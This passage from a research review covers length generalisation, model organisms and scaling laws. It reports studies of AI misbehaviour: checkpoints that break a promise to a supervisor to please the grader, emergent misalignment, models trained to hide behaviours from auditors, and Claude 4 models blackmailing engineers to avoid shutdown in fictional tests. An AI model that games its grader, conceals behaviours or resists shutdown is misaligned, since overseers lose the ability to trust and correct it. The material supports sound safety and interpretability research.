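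To separate them, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of a checkpoint, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, these preferences are reversed. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. They used documents instead of a prompt because a capable model may recognise a preference stated in a prompt as a test and respond to the test.

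| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In 14 other coding evaluations, the grader's supposed preferences also tended to gain influence during training relative to those of users or developers, while results for pairs of other authorities changed much less. This makes it less likely that the later checkpoint had simply become more responsive to any document. The trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others.

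These checkpoints were not the released model, and later safety training may have changed the behaviour. The measurement also doesn't show whether a model values approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. The behaviour is still a much closer match to goal misgeneralisation than a distracting key, because the researchers did not build it in and it grew as training continued.

More varied training worked in CoinRun but may not work here. When the coin is moved, an agent with the wrong goal loses reward, so training can correct it. A model that correctly predicts its grader gets full reward on every training task, however varied the tasks are. Højmark and colleagues therefore doubt that greater variety would be enough. Minimax regret has the same problem, because it needs the reward to be correct in the cases where the two goals conflict. If the grader is wrong in those cases,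 a model that follows it has no regret to reduce.

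## Which small tasks do transformers extend to longer inputs?

Small transformers can extend some tasks to much longer inputs, mainly those they can solve by counting symbols or looking up a single symbol. They usually fail when every symbol can change the answer, or when one look-up depends on another. Theories of what transformers can compute predict these failures better than the successes. Success in a small network is weak evidence that a language model will manage the same task.

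Length generalisation helps show whether a network has learned a rule, because a rule such as "put these numbers in order" applies to lists of any length, while a shortcut may work only on short ones. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers to sort lists of 16 different whole numbers, and every network learned to do so perfectly. When the researchers removed the second attention layer, some networks still sorted perfectly and the others got almost every list wrong, so different starting parameters had led to two methods. The networks that needed both layers sorted much longer lists almost perfectly, but those that needed only the first did not.

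The explanation is that the numbers in longer lists are closer together. Sixteen numbers drawn from 1 to 512 are about 30 apart on average, while 256 are about 2 apart. The one-layer method can't sort runs of consecutive numbers even in a short list, but random short lists almost never contain such runs, so this weakness hardly affects the training loss. Failure on longer inputs may therefore come from a pattern that was possible in training but very rare. The more elaborate method isn't always better. When Gatmiry and colleagues trained networks to find the smallest number in a list, those that relied on one attention layer did better on longer lists.

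### Majority, parity, brackets and hops

Much of the research uses a handful of simple tasks:

| Task | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | Are at least half of the bits 1? | 10110: yes, three of five |
| Parity | Is the number of 1s odd? | 10110: yes. 10111: no |
| Dyck-1 | Do the brackets balance? | (()()): yes.)(: no, because the third bracket closes nothing |
| Dyck-2 | Do two kinds of bracket balance? | ([]): yes. ([)]: no |

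In k-hop induction, the network starts at the last symbol, finds the most recent earlier copy of it, and moves to the symbol just after that copy. This is one hop, which is what an induction head does, and the network has to make *k* of them. In the sequence b d a b c a, the last symbol is a. The earlier a is in third place and b follows it, so the one-hop answer is b. The earlier copy of that b is in first place and d follows it, so the two-hop answer is d.

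### What a transformer can represent

Researchers use C-RASP, a small programming language, to work out which tasks transformers can solve at any length. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes it as the standard formalism for this purpose. In its basic form, a program can move information along a sequence only by counting how many symbols so far have some property (prefix counting). It can then add, subtract and compare the counts. An attention head can do the counting by averaging, as in the Tracr network that tracked the fraction of "x" symbols.

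Majority needs two counts and one comparison, and Dyck-1 needs slightly more work. In `())(`, the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing brackets is 1, 0, −1 and 0 after successive symbols. The final 0 shows that the string has equally many of each, and the −1 shows that a bracket closed too early. A program can mark every position where the difference is negative, count the marks, and accept the string only if that count and the final difference are both 0.

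Parity is different because a C-RASP program can easily count the 1s but cannot determine whether an arbitrarily large count is odd. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) proved in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* that no C-RASP program computes parity, even with some added information about positions.

They also proved a theorem connecting C-RASP to learning. It concerns an idealised learner that is given every input up to some length and picks nearly the simplest transformer that fits them all. If the task has a C-RASP program and that length is great enough, the chosen transformer is also correct on inputs twice as long. This works because only finitely many algorithms are simple enough to be candidates, and longer inputs eventually rule out each wrong one. But the theorem doesn't say how long the inputs must be, and ordinary training uses only a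 sample of them.

The theory agreed with experiments on 17 regular languages, which are sets of strings that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise. Huang and colleagues trained transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of 101 to 150. They found C-RASP programs for 13 of the languages, and the transformers generalised on all 13. They proved that the other four have no such program, and the transformers failed on those. Recognising one of the four requires only checking whether the last symbol other than e is b, which is easy for older recurrent networks. The researchers picked training settings that worked well up to length 100, so the successes show only that suitable settings exist.

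*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) examines how much data a learner needs. It predicts that using a fixed number of training tokens for longer strings can be much better than using them for more strings, because informative events, such as runs of consecutive numbers in the sorting task, are more common in long strings.

### What training finds

Chiang and Cholak (2022) built a transformer by hand that computes parity, but could not produce one by training. Hahn and Rofin (2024) explain this in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* using average sensitivity, the number of input bits that would each change the answer if flipped, averaged over all inputs of a given length.

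For three-bit majority, flipping one bit of 000 or 111 doesn't change the answer. In each of the other six strings, two of the three flips change it, so the average sensitivity is 6 × 2 / 8 = 1.5. For parity, every flip changes the answer, so the average sensitivity is 3. The gap widens quickly with length, because parity's sensitivity is *n* and majority's grows only as √*n*. At 101 bits, the average sensitivity is 101 for parity and about 8 for majority.

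Hahn and Rofin proved that if a transformer's sensitivity grows in proportion to the input length, tiny random changes to its parameters will substantially change its answers on long enough inputs. The correct settings for parity are therefore isolated points that gradient descent is unlikely to hit exactly, and almost correct settings fail on long enough inputs. In networks trained on 4 to 30 bits, the effect of such random changes rose steadily with length for parity, but was orders of magnitude smaller and hardly rose for majority. The theorem describes the shape of the loss in the limit of very long inputs, so it doesn't directly show what happens during training.

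Writing down intermediate results removes the difficulty with parity. For 10110, the running parities are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1, and each depends only on the previous parity and the current bit. When Hahn and Rofin trained a transformer to output the running parities, small parameter changes had little effect even at lengths of around 300.

Extra computation without written steps is a less dependable way to extend a task to longer inputs. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) studies looped transformers, which apply the same layers repeatedly, so they can do more work on longer problems. The better of two designs worked on longer versions of a repeated polynomial calculation for every composite modulus tested, but for only one prime modulus, 11.

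### Seven theories and nineteen tasks

Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, compared the predictions of C-RASP, sensitivity and five other theories on 19 tasks. The tasks included those above, as well as looking up symbols by position, adding binary numbers and finding paths through graphs. When nobody had worked out what a theory predicted for a task, they usually proved the prediction themselves.

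They tested the predictions in three ways:

- **In distribution:** They trained a transformer with four layers and a width of 256 on inputs of a single size, between 8 and 256, and tested it on new inputs of that size.
- **Longer inputs:** They trained networks on sizes 8 to 32 and tested them on sizes up to 256. They tried three sizes of network and nine positional encodings, which are ways of marking each symbol's place in the sequence.
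- **Language models:** They gave five pretrained models a description of each task and three solved examples, with inputs of sizes up to 128.

Every configuration in the first two tests ran with five seeds. To solve a task, a network had to score at least 90% on a scale where 0% is the accuracy of the best constant guess, which means 95% accuracy on a balanced yes-or-no question. A task counted as easy if any one run or model solved it at the largest size, so training can solve an "easy" task but may not usually do so. For longer inputs, the same trained network had to succeed at every size up to the largest.

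The table shows how many of each theory's predictions matched the results. The last row is a baseline worked out from the published grades.

| Theory | How it models a transformer | In distribution | Longer inputs | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | Each attention head picks out one earlier position | 15 of 19 | 10 of 16 | 11 of 17 |
| AC⁰ | Shallow circuits that cannot count | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
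| TC⁰ | Shallow circuits that can count | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
| C-RASP | Prefix counting | 16 of 19 | 13 of 16 | 12 of 17 |
| MPC | Computers exchanging limited messages in a few rounds | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
| BAPO | Limited information passing from earlier to later symbols | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
| Sensitivity | Hard if average sensitivity grows in proportion to length | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
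| Calling every task hard | None | 11 of 19 | 10 of 16 | 15 of 17 |

C-RASP did best of the six theories that cover every task. On all three tests, TC⁰ and MPC did worse than a baseline of labelling every task hard. No theory beat that baseline for language models.

Across all seven theories, 34 of 40 "hard" predictions matched the in-distribution results, compared with 47 of 83 "easy" ones. For longer inputs, 27 of 34 "hard" predictions and 33 of 68 "easy" ones matched the results. Part of this gap arises because most tasks turned out to be hard. Many "easy" predictions also have a weak basis, either a hand-built solution that training may never find or a theory that merely doesn't rule the task out.

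A theory can also correctly predict that a task is hard but give the wrong reason. According to several theories, transformers cannot express parity, but Altabaa and colleagues' networks could not even fit their training data. With 65,536 examples of eight-bit strings, training accuracy was between 49.7% and 59.1%, although each of the 256 possible strings appeared about 256 times. This points to a problem with learning, as Hahn and Rofin had argued. It may also reflect short training, since each network got only 2,048 updates. In the best-known grokking run, test accuracy had barely changed after nearly fifty times as many. Some of Hahn and Rofin's networks learned parity on 25 bits.

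The small networks also could not learn to detect whether a graph contained a particular connection when trained only on the final answer. Altabaa and colleagues then put the question before the list of connections and gave the networks more feedback by labelling each connection as a match or not. With both changes, the networks solved the task at every size except 128, where the best score was 87%.

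Whether transformers extended a task to longer inputs depended heavily on the positional encoding, and no single encoding worked for every task. Transformers extended one-hop induction with encodings based on relative distance, in 5 of the 27 combinations of network size and encoding. They extended Dyck-1 with unlimited nesting only without a positional encoding, in one seed of one combination. This task was graded as hard in the in-distribution test, probably in part because that test used only one encoding.

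Altabaa and colleagues treat one-hop induction as evidence against C-RASP, which predicts that the task is hard. Their test is weaker than it looks, because a network that looked back only as far as its longest training input would pass at length 256. Each symbol in their sequences is chosen at random from the three that differ from the symbol before it, so the earlier copy of the last symbol is four places back on average, and more than 32 places back in fewer than one sequence in 200,000. Their proof about looking up a table entry by its key is a better argument. One ordinary attention head can do this with a width that grows with the number of bits in the key, while a C-RASP program has to grow almost in proportion to the number of entries.

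### The same tasks in language models

The study also allows a direct comparison between small networks and language models. The in-distribution grades agree with the language-model grades on 11 of the 17 tasks that both attempted. The six disagreements are:

| Task | Small network | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | Solved | Failed |
| Looking up a symbol by position | Solved | Failed |
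| Dyck-1, limited nesting | Solved | Failed |
| Dyck-2, limited nesting | Solved | Failed |
| One-hop induction | Solved | Failed |
| Finding a connection in a graph | Failed | Solved |

The small network and the language models had the same result on 11 of the 17 tasks, but on ten of those both failed. The only task both solved was checking whether all the bits, or any of them, are 1. Language models solved one of the six tasks the small network could do and one of the eleven it could not, so the small network's result was almost no help in predicting theirs.

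The conditions were far from equal, however, because the small networks trained on up to 65,536 examples of the exact task, while the language models were given three. For the bracket tasks, a model had to list every symbol that could legally follow each prefix. At size 128 this meant 257 lists, and a single mistake made the whole answer wrong. The five language models were GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all well behind today's best.

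Altabaa and colleagues had also turned reasoning off, because the seven theories describe an answer produced in one pass. When they let GPT-5 reason at medium effort, it solved most of the tasks up to size 128. The exceptions were the bracket tasks, binary addition, and checking whether the bits at three given positions were all 1. They attribute the bracket failures mainly to the answer format. On binary addition, between 3% and 25% of responses ran out of tokens, depending on the format, but excluding these would not have changed the grade. GPT-5 did solve parity and path-finding, which the small networks had failed. This fits Hahn and Rofin's result on written steps, and it means that single-pass limits are little guide to what a model can do when it can reason at length before answering.

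When a model does answer directly, some limits seen in small networks persist. Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Born a Transformer*, tested Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on copying and retrieval. According to C-RASP with added positional information, copying extends to longer inputs if no symbol repeats, but not if symbols do. The models copied strings of up to 50 symbols almost perfectly even with repeats, so the limit at first seemed not to apply to them.

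The problem of ambiguous words reappeared when models copied passages of about 500 tokens of meaningless Latin-like text. If "dolor" comes before "sit" in one place and "amet" in another, an induction head that uses only "dolor" cannot determine which word should come next. The models' copying errors began mainly at such words.

Pretraining had also made it harder for the models to find the symbol before a given one than the symbol after it, although the two tasks are equally difficult in theory. Fine-tuning removed this difference on the tasks that the theory predicts should extend to longer inputs. Veitsman and colleagues conclude that pretraining strengthens some abilities but does not remove the underlying limits.

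### Abstract puzzles on larger grids

Abstract puzzles raise a similar question about size. In ARC puzzles, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. In *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks*, Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) used programs that each generate many puzzles with the same kind of rule, and fine-tuned three small language models in over 1,000 training and evaluation runs.

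The best model, Qwen3-1.7B, solved 54.4% of new puzzles from families it had trained on, but at most 3.5% of the original ARC evaluation puzzles. Those puzzles are harder as well as unfamiliar, so the drop doesn't measure generalisation alone. Changing the size of the grid is a cleaner test, because the families of rules stay the same:

| Model | Trained on small grids: small / large test | Trained on large grids: large / small test |
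|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.5% / 24.3% | 65.0% / 51.4% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 53.1% / 12.7% | 42.4% / 36.4% |
| T5Gemma | 64.4% / 5.9% | 33.9% / 45.0% |

All three models did much worse when trained on small grids and tested on large ones, which also take more tokens to write out. Performance fell far less in the other direction, and T5Gemma even improved. As with the strings, long training examples seem more useful than short ones. Each result comes from a single seed, but the gaps are large and occur in all three models.

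The models also scored higher when they wrote a short Python program to transform the grid instead of writing out the transformed grid itself. Qwen3's score rose from 44.3% to 52.3% and Qwen1.5-MoE's from 33.7% to 59.0%. A model that scores low on the grids may therefore still have found the rule.

### The same procedure in code, graphs and prose

*Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (Lin, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) presents each planning problem in three forms: ordinary prose, a graph of steps, and Python code with its input. The problems ask for the shortest time in which someone could finish a job when some steps can overlap. If boiling water takes 10 minutes, chopping vegetables takes 5, and cooking takes 15 once both are done, the answer is 25 minutes. In all three forms, the solution is the length of the longest path through the steps.

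Models with 1 to 8 billion parameters were trained on problems written as graphs, code or prose, then tested on all three versions. Models trained on graphs or code usually became good at that version but did not reliably improve on prose. This held for four training methods, including reinforcement learning, and larger models did not show a clearly different pattern. A model can evidently learn to solve a problem in one notation without learning a procedure it can use in another.

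Training on graphs was still useful as preparation. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 78.2% of the prose problems after 40 steps of reinforcement learning on graphs followed by 40 on prose, compared with 69.8% after 80 steps on prose alone. The reverse order gave only 43.1%, perhaps because the model lost some of its skill with prose while training on graphs. A similar comparison using code gave a smaller gain in mathematics (43.5% against 38.5%) and none in physics (55.0% against 55.5%).

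## Can a behaviour trained into a small language model stand in for one that arises by itself?

A planted behaviour can stand in for one that arises by itself when the aim is to show that a certain kind of training data causes a certain kind of misbehaviour, even in models with half a billion parameters. Finding a planted behaviour is much weaker evidence that a tool will find a natural one, because the tool's success depends heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour.

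### How researchers make a model organism

Developers don't know in advance which unwanted behaviours a large model will pick up, so researchers often test detection tools on a model organism, a model they have deliberately trained to show a particular behaviour. They know what a tool should find, so they can score it.

Researchers usually train a behaviour into a model by narrow fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on data about that one behaviour. The data can be chats in which the assistant shows the behaviour (demonstrations) or documents that describe it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, used both to plant behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B. They trained some models on 3,000 demonstrations and 3,000 ordinary chats. They trained others on 40,000 invented reports of tests in which a fictional AI called PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. When told that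 they were PRISM-4, these models behaved as the reports described.

The researchers then check that the behaviour appears when it should, and only then. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained models to bring up submarines whenever the subject was military. They tested each model on 435 prompts about military matters and 1,000 about other subjects.

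This training takes little compute because pretraining is already complete. Szablewski and colleagues usually needed about half an hour on one GPU, and 80 documents were enough to give one small model a mild preference for Italian food. Sheshadri and colleagues used a large model, Llama 3.3 70B, but adjusted only a small set of added parameters. The training run for a model organism is often small, even when the model is large.

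### Misbehaviour that spreads beyond its training data

In 2025, Betley, Warncke and colleagues reported that models they had fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment (published in *Nature* in January 2026). In *Model organisms for emergent misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues reproduced the effect in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. Their training data included bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement of extreme sports.

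The researchers trained only the narrow behaviour into these models. The broader misbehaviour arose by itself, so emergent misalignment is a finding about generalisation, much like the finding that the CoinRun agent learned to run to the end of the level. The effect also occurs in small models, so it doesn't need a frontier model's size or sophistication.

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) gives rates for three models of this kind. Each model answered 168 questions outside its training subject, eight times per question. The share of misaligned answers was 26.8% for the model trained on medical advice, 34.5% for finance and 27.3% for sports. Most answers were still acceptable, so a test with only a few questions could easily miss the problem.

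The same study measured how much fine-tuning raised the probability of a misaligned answer relative to an aligned answer to the same question. This relative probability rose for all 50 pairs of answers in the medical and finance models, and for 49 in the sports model. The misaligned answers all came from the medical model, yet the average shift was about as large in the other two (0.45 for medicine, 0.47 for finance and 0.41 for sports). Three different kinds of bad advice seem to have pushed the models in a similar direction, though this doesn't show that the same internal components are responsible.

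It is still unclear why a model trained on bad medical advice doesn't learn only to give bad medical advice. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) tests several possible explanations. One is that a narrow solution exists and a different training schedule would find it. The researchers tried several schedules on one dataset, but found no convincing run that behaved better in general while fitting the training data equally well. This is mild evidence against the explanation, because they could try only some of the possible schedules.

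The model's state before fine-tuning was more informative. Its activations on a test question could predict how misaligned its answer to that question would be after fine-tuning on bad advice. Fine-tuning also moved the activations in similar directions on training and test questions. These results suggest that fine-tuning makes a fairly general change to the model, and that the effect on each question depends on how the model already represented it. This fits with a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues, which found that "persona features", internal directions associated with kinds of character, can control emergent misalignment.

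If the starting model matters this much, researchers can infer little about one model's misalignment rate from another's. The effect is well established, but they have to measure its size again for each model and dataset.

### The traces that narrow fine-tuning leaves

A general change is also easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) looked for it in text unrelated to the planted behaviour. The researchers ran the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 text samples, recorded the middle-layer activations for the first five tokens, and averaged the differences between the two models' activations.

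They read the result in two ways. First, they translated it into the words it most resembled. For a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, these included "stocks", "options" and "investments". Second, they used the difference to steer the fine-tuned model. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered model wrote about high-growth stocks.

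The method worked on 33 model organisms, built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The organisms included models with false beliefs, models that hid a secret word and six of Turner and colleagues' misaligned models. Minder and colleagues also gave the results to a GPT-5 agent and asked it to work out what each model had been trained to do. This agent identified the general aim more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models, and did over 30 times better on specific details.

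The likely cause is that all the fine-tuning examples share a subject. A model can lower its loss on them by favouring that subject in every context, and nothing in the data penalises it for this. When the researchers removed the average difference from the activations, the model got worse on its fine-tuning data and better on unrelated text, as we would expect if this bias were a form of overfitting.

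Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data should help, because a constant lean towards finance makes a model worse at predicting text about anything else. Minder and colleagues found that mixing removed most of the trace, even with one unrelated example for every ten about the behaviour. But in some cases the model also learned the intended behaviour less well. A weaker behaviour is harder to detect anyway, so the weakening may account for part of the improvement in realism.

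These traces are a problem when model organisms are used to test detection tools. A behaviour that arises in ordinary training comes from data on thousands of subjects, so it may leave no such trace. The sleeper-agent detector described earlier may look better than it is because researchers had also planted the behaviour it detects.

### Audits of models with hidden behaviours

AuditBench was designed to make this kind of testing harder and more varied. It covers 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Many of the models readily disclosed their behaviour when asked, which a model trained to hide it might not do, so Sheshadri and colleagues trained them to stop, using one of two methods. The first trained the model on answers that didn't reveal the behaviour. The second, called KTO, also penalised disclosures.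 With two ways of training in each behaviour and two ways of suppressing disclosures, there are 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The researchers counted a run as a success if any guess was right, and ran the agent 16 times for every combination of model and tool. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used a second model to write many openings for texts, which the audited model then continued outside the chat format.

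The training method affected the agent's success about as much as the choice of tool did. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents with the milder protection against confessing, and in 22.2% on models trained on demonstrations and then with KTO. The best tool reached 86.6% on the first group, probably because a model trained on documents about its own behaviour will write similar documents when allowed to. On the second group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve did worse.

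Tools that read or change activations raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easier document-trained models, but lowered it slightly on models trained with KTO. A researcher who tested the tools on only one kind of model would have drawn the wrong conclusion about their usefulness on the other.

Some of the failures came from the agent. In two thirds of the runs where it could use text completion without help from a second model, it never did. In other runs, misleading evidence distracted it. For example, steering a model towards honesty often produced false confessions of misbehaviour, which the agent then investigated. A low success rate may therefore mean that the agent used a good tool badly.

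AuditBench also does not establish why some training methods produce behaviours that are easier to detect than others. Every model showed its behaviour more than the original Llama did, but the researchers did not make the behaviours equally strong. A model that flatters users in nearly every answer is easier to catch than one that does so occasionally, regardless of how the two work internally.

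### One behaviour planted in seven ways

Szablewski and colleagues removed most of this difficulty by training the same behaviour into models in several ways and making it about equally strong each time. They chose three harmless behaviours: giving false advice about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, and mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used two base models, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, each with about a billion parameters.

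Six of their seven methods fine-tune a finished model on demonstrations, documents or preference pairs, either alone or mixed half and half with unrelated data. Each preference pair contains two answers to the same prompt, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other.

The seventh method, integrated DPO, is meant to imitate how a behaviour might arise by accident. OLMo's developers have published all its training data, including about 378,000 preference pairs from a late stage of training. Szablewski and colleagues repeated that stage using data in which less than 2.5% of the pairs were about the planted behaviour. One run took about four hours on four GPUs. For Gemma, whose training data is not public, they added a similar stage of preference training.

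They measured strength as the share of answers to relevant prompts that showed the behaviour, and adjusted the learning rate and the amount of training until the seven versions matched. In the OLMo models, this share was about 30% for cakes, 12% for Italian food and 77% for submarines. For each behaviour, nearly all versions were within six percentage points of the integrated one. On unrelated prompts, the behaviour appeared in 0.14% of answers on average.

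The researchers then tried four interpretability methods:

- An **activation oracle** is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. An investigator model that doesn't know the planted behaviour reads the descriptions and guesses what it is.
- **Steering** here uses the difference between the model's activations and those of an earlier version. An investigator compares the model's output with and without it.
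- The **logit lens** converts activations from inside the network directly into probabilities for words. The score is the total probability of words related to the behaviour.
- The **Jacobian lens** does the same but corrects for the way representations change from layer to layer.

In the main tests, all four worked on the difference between the model organism and the version of the model from before the relevant training. Even with this advantage, their success varied enormously. These are the logit-lens results for the OLMo submarine models in the final layer, where each of them scored highest:

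| Training method | Military answers mentioning submarines | Probability on related words |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated preference pairs | 80.5% | 0.034 |
| Preference pairs, mixed | 77.5% | 0.095 |
| Preference pairs, unmixed | 74.9% | 0.208 |
| Demonstrations, mixed | 76.6% | 0.162 |
| Demonstrations, unmixed | 75.2% | 0.687 |

The last model referred to submarines slightly less often than the first but scored 20 times as high. The result also depended on the layer, as the same model had the lowest score of the five, 0.003, one layer earlier.

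No ranking of the methods held in every case. The integrated models usually had the lowest or second-lowest scores with activation oracles and steering, but with the logit lens, the integrated Italian-food model scored higher than most of the others. Changing the base model or rewriting the training data sometimes changed the ranking too. When the researchers generated new data for the submarine models, the behaviour was just as strong but generally harder to detect.

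Mixing in unrelated data was less reliable than Minder and colleagues had found. In eight comparisons using activation oracles on OLMo models, mixing clearly lowered accuracy in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. The studies used different models, behaviours and methods, so the disagreement has several possible causes. One is that Szablewski and colleagues kept the behaviour equally strong with and without mixing, while in the earlier work mixing may have looked more effective partly because it weakened the behaviour.

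Random variation probably does not explain the differences between methods. Retraining the OLMo cake models with the data in two other orders changed the scores very little. But the tools found little in most of the cake models to begin with, so the scores had little room to vary. The researchers did not repeat this check on the behaviours that were easier to detect.

### Copies that are harder to read

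The largest effect came from distillation, in which one model (the student) learns from another's answers. The teachers were the seven trained versions and an eighth model that had only received instructions in its prompt. Combining these with three behaviours, two base models, and student data with or without unrelated prompts gave 8 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 96 students. Each student had a different base model from its teacher, because models that share one can pass on traits through data that seems unrelated to those traits.

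The students of trained teachers showed the behaviours about as often as their teachers did, but activation oracles were much worse at finding them:

| Models | Average accuracy with activation oracles |
|---|---|
| All directly trained models | 41.1% |
| Integrated preference pairs only | 10.8% |
| All students of trained teachers | 16.3% |
| Students of teachers trained on demonstrations | 28.9% |
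| Students of teachers trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Students of teachers trained on preference pairs | 5.6% |

The researchers found similar trends with the other three methods on the students they tested. They suggest that ordinary model organisms are easy to read partly because their training data has an unnatural style, which a student doesn't pick up because it learns the behaviour from its teacher's normal answers. They did not test this explanation, and it doesn't fully account for the students of prompted teachers. Those students also learned from a model's own answers, yet activation oracles read them rather well. Some also showed the behaviour on unrelated prompts, which may have made them easier to detect.

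### What matching can and can't settle

Matching how often the models show a behaviour matters because a detection score depends on both how strongly a model shows the behaviour and how easily it can be detected in the model's internals. Suppose one model mentions submarines in 80% of military answers and another in 20%, and a tool finds the behaviour only in the first. The tool may be too insensitive to detect the behaviour at the lower rate, or the second model may store it in a form that is harder to read. If both models mention submarines in about 77% of military answers, insensitivity to a lower rate is a much less likely explanation.

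Models matched on how often they show a behaviour can still differ in other ways. To reach similar rates on cakes, OLMo needed 960 documents, 3,584 demonstrations or 378,301 preference pairs in the integrated run. The comparison is therefore between whole training recipes, including training length, and can't isolate the effect of the type of data. The OLMo submarine models trained on documents also behaved differently despite the matching. An investigator could often guess their behaviour from ordinary output alone, so the researchers left them out of the main results.

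Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing an interpretability tool on several behaviours, several training methods and more than one base model, and not treating any single model's result as meaningful by itself. They also recommend matching the strength of the behaviour and reporting it. For difficult cases, they suggest using student models whose teachers were trained on preference pairs. These students are at least as hard to interpret as the integrated models and take far fewer resources to train.

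That advice is sensible, but a harder test is not necessarily more realistic. Even in the integrated models, someone chose the behaviour and wrote the data for it. The behaviours were also harmless and the models tiny, so the study doesn't show how readable deception would be in a frontier model. It found that a high score on one type of model organism is a poor guide to the score on another, and there is little reason to expect it to be a better guide for a behaviour that nobody deliberately trained.

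Another difficulty is that the study's strongest results required an earlier version of the model, and a developer investigating a strange behaviour may not know which earlier version lacks it. The tools usually did much worse when the researchers used only the finished model.

### Narrow training in a developer's own models

In fictional tests, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down, a behaviour that arose by itself. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this mainly to a gap in safety training. That training had consisted almost entirely of chats, whereas in the tests the model acted on its own with tools. They think the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in stories. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the test gave the AI a name other than Claude, which supports this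 explanation.

Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant declining to misbehave in dilemmas similar to those in the test cut its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasons cut the rate to about 3%, and nearly three times as much of this data cut it to about 1%. But training on such dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate, broader set of automated audits. This makes the remedy risky, because the test may no longer detect a problem that remains largely unsolved.

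A very different dataset, in which the person asking for help faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice, worked better. With three million tokens of these conversations, the model did as well on the original tests as it had with 85 million tokens of dilemmas like those in the tests, and it did better in the broader audits. The result depended heavily on the quality of the advice. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's description of how it should behave), the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

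It is unclear why narrow training on bad advice made models worse in general (emergent misalignment), while narrow training on good behaviour mostly improved the behaviour in the training examples. One possible explanation is that the effects of training generalise when the examples reveal something about the assistant's character or reasons, and stay narrow when the examples only show which action to take. The results with ethical reasoning and advice fit this explanation. However, the two lines of research use different models, data and tests, and nobody has compared good and bad examples under matched conditions.

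Training before fine-tuning also affects the result. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the values the models were meant to have, then fine-tuned them. Models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on beforehand. Like the results on emergent misalignment, this means that a fine-tuning experiment on a small open model may turn out differently on a developer's model, even with the same data.

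The improvements that Kutasov and colleagues found lasted through later reinforcement learning, and Anthropic has used these methods in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. But the methods don't seem to have solved the general problem. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic therefore expects to depend more on tools that read activations, the same kind of tool whose scores vary so much between model organisms.

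## How well do small training runs predict large ones?

Researchers can use a series of small language models to predict, to within about 0.3%, the final loss of a model trained with hundreds of times more compute, if they follow a consistent recipe and tune the small models well. Small runs are less reliable for choosing training data or predicting which tasks the large model will be able to do. The small models have a similar design to the large one and the same objective, so this is a much smaller extrapolation than one from a box-pushing puzzle to a chatbot.

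### The scaling law

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's loss to its size and the amount of its training data. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, write the usual one as

*L*(*p*, *d*) = ε + ζ/*p*^ι + η/*d*^κ,

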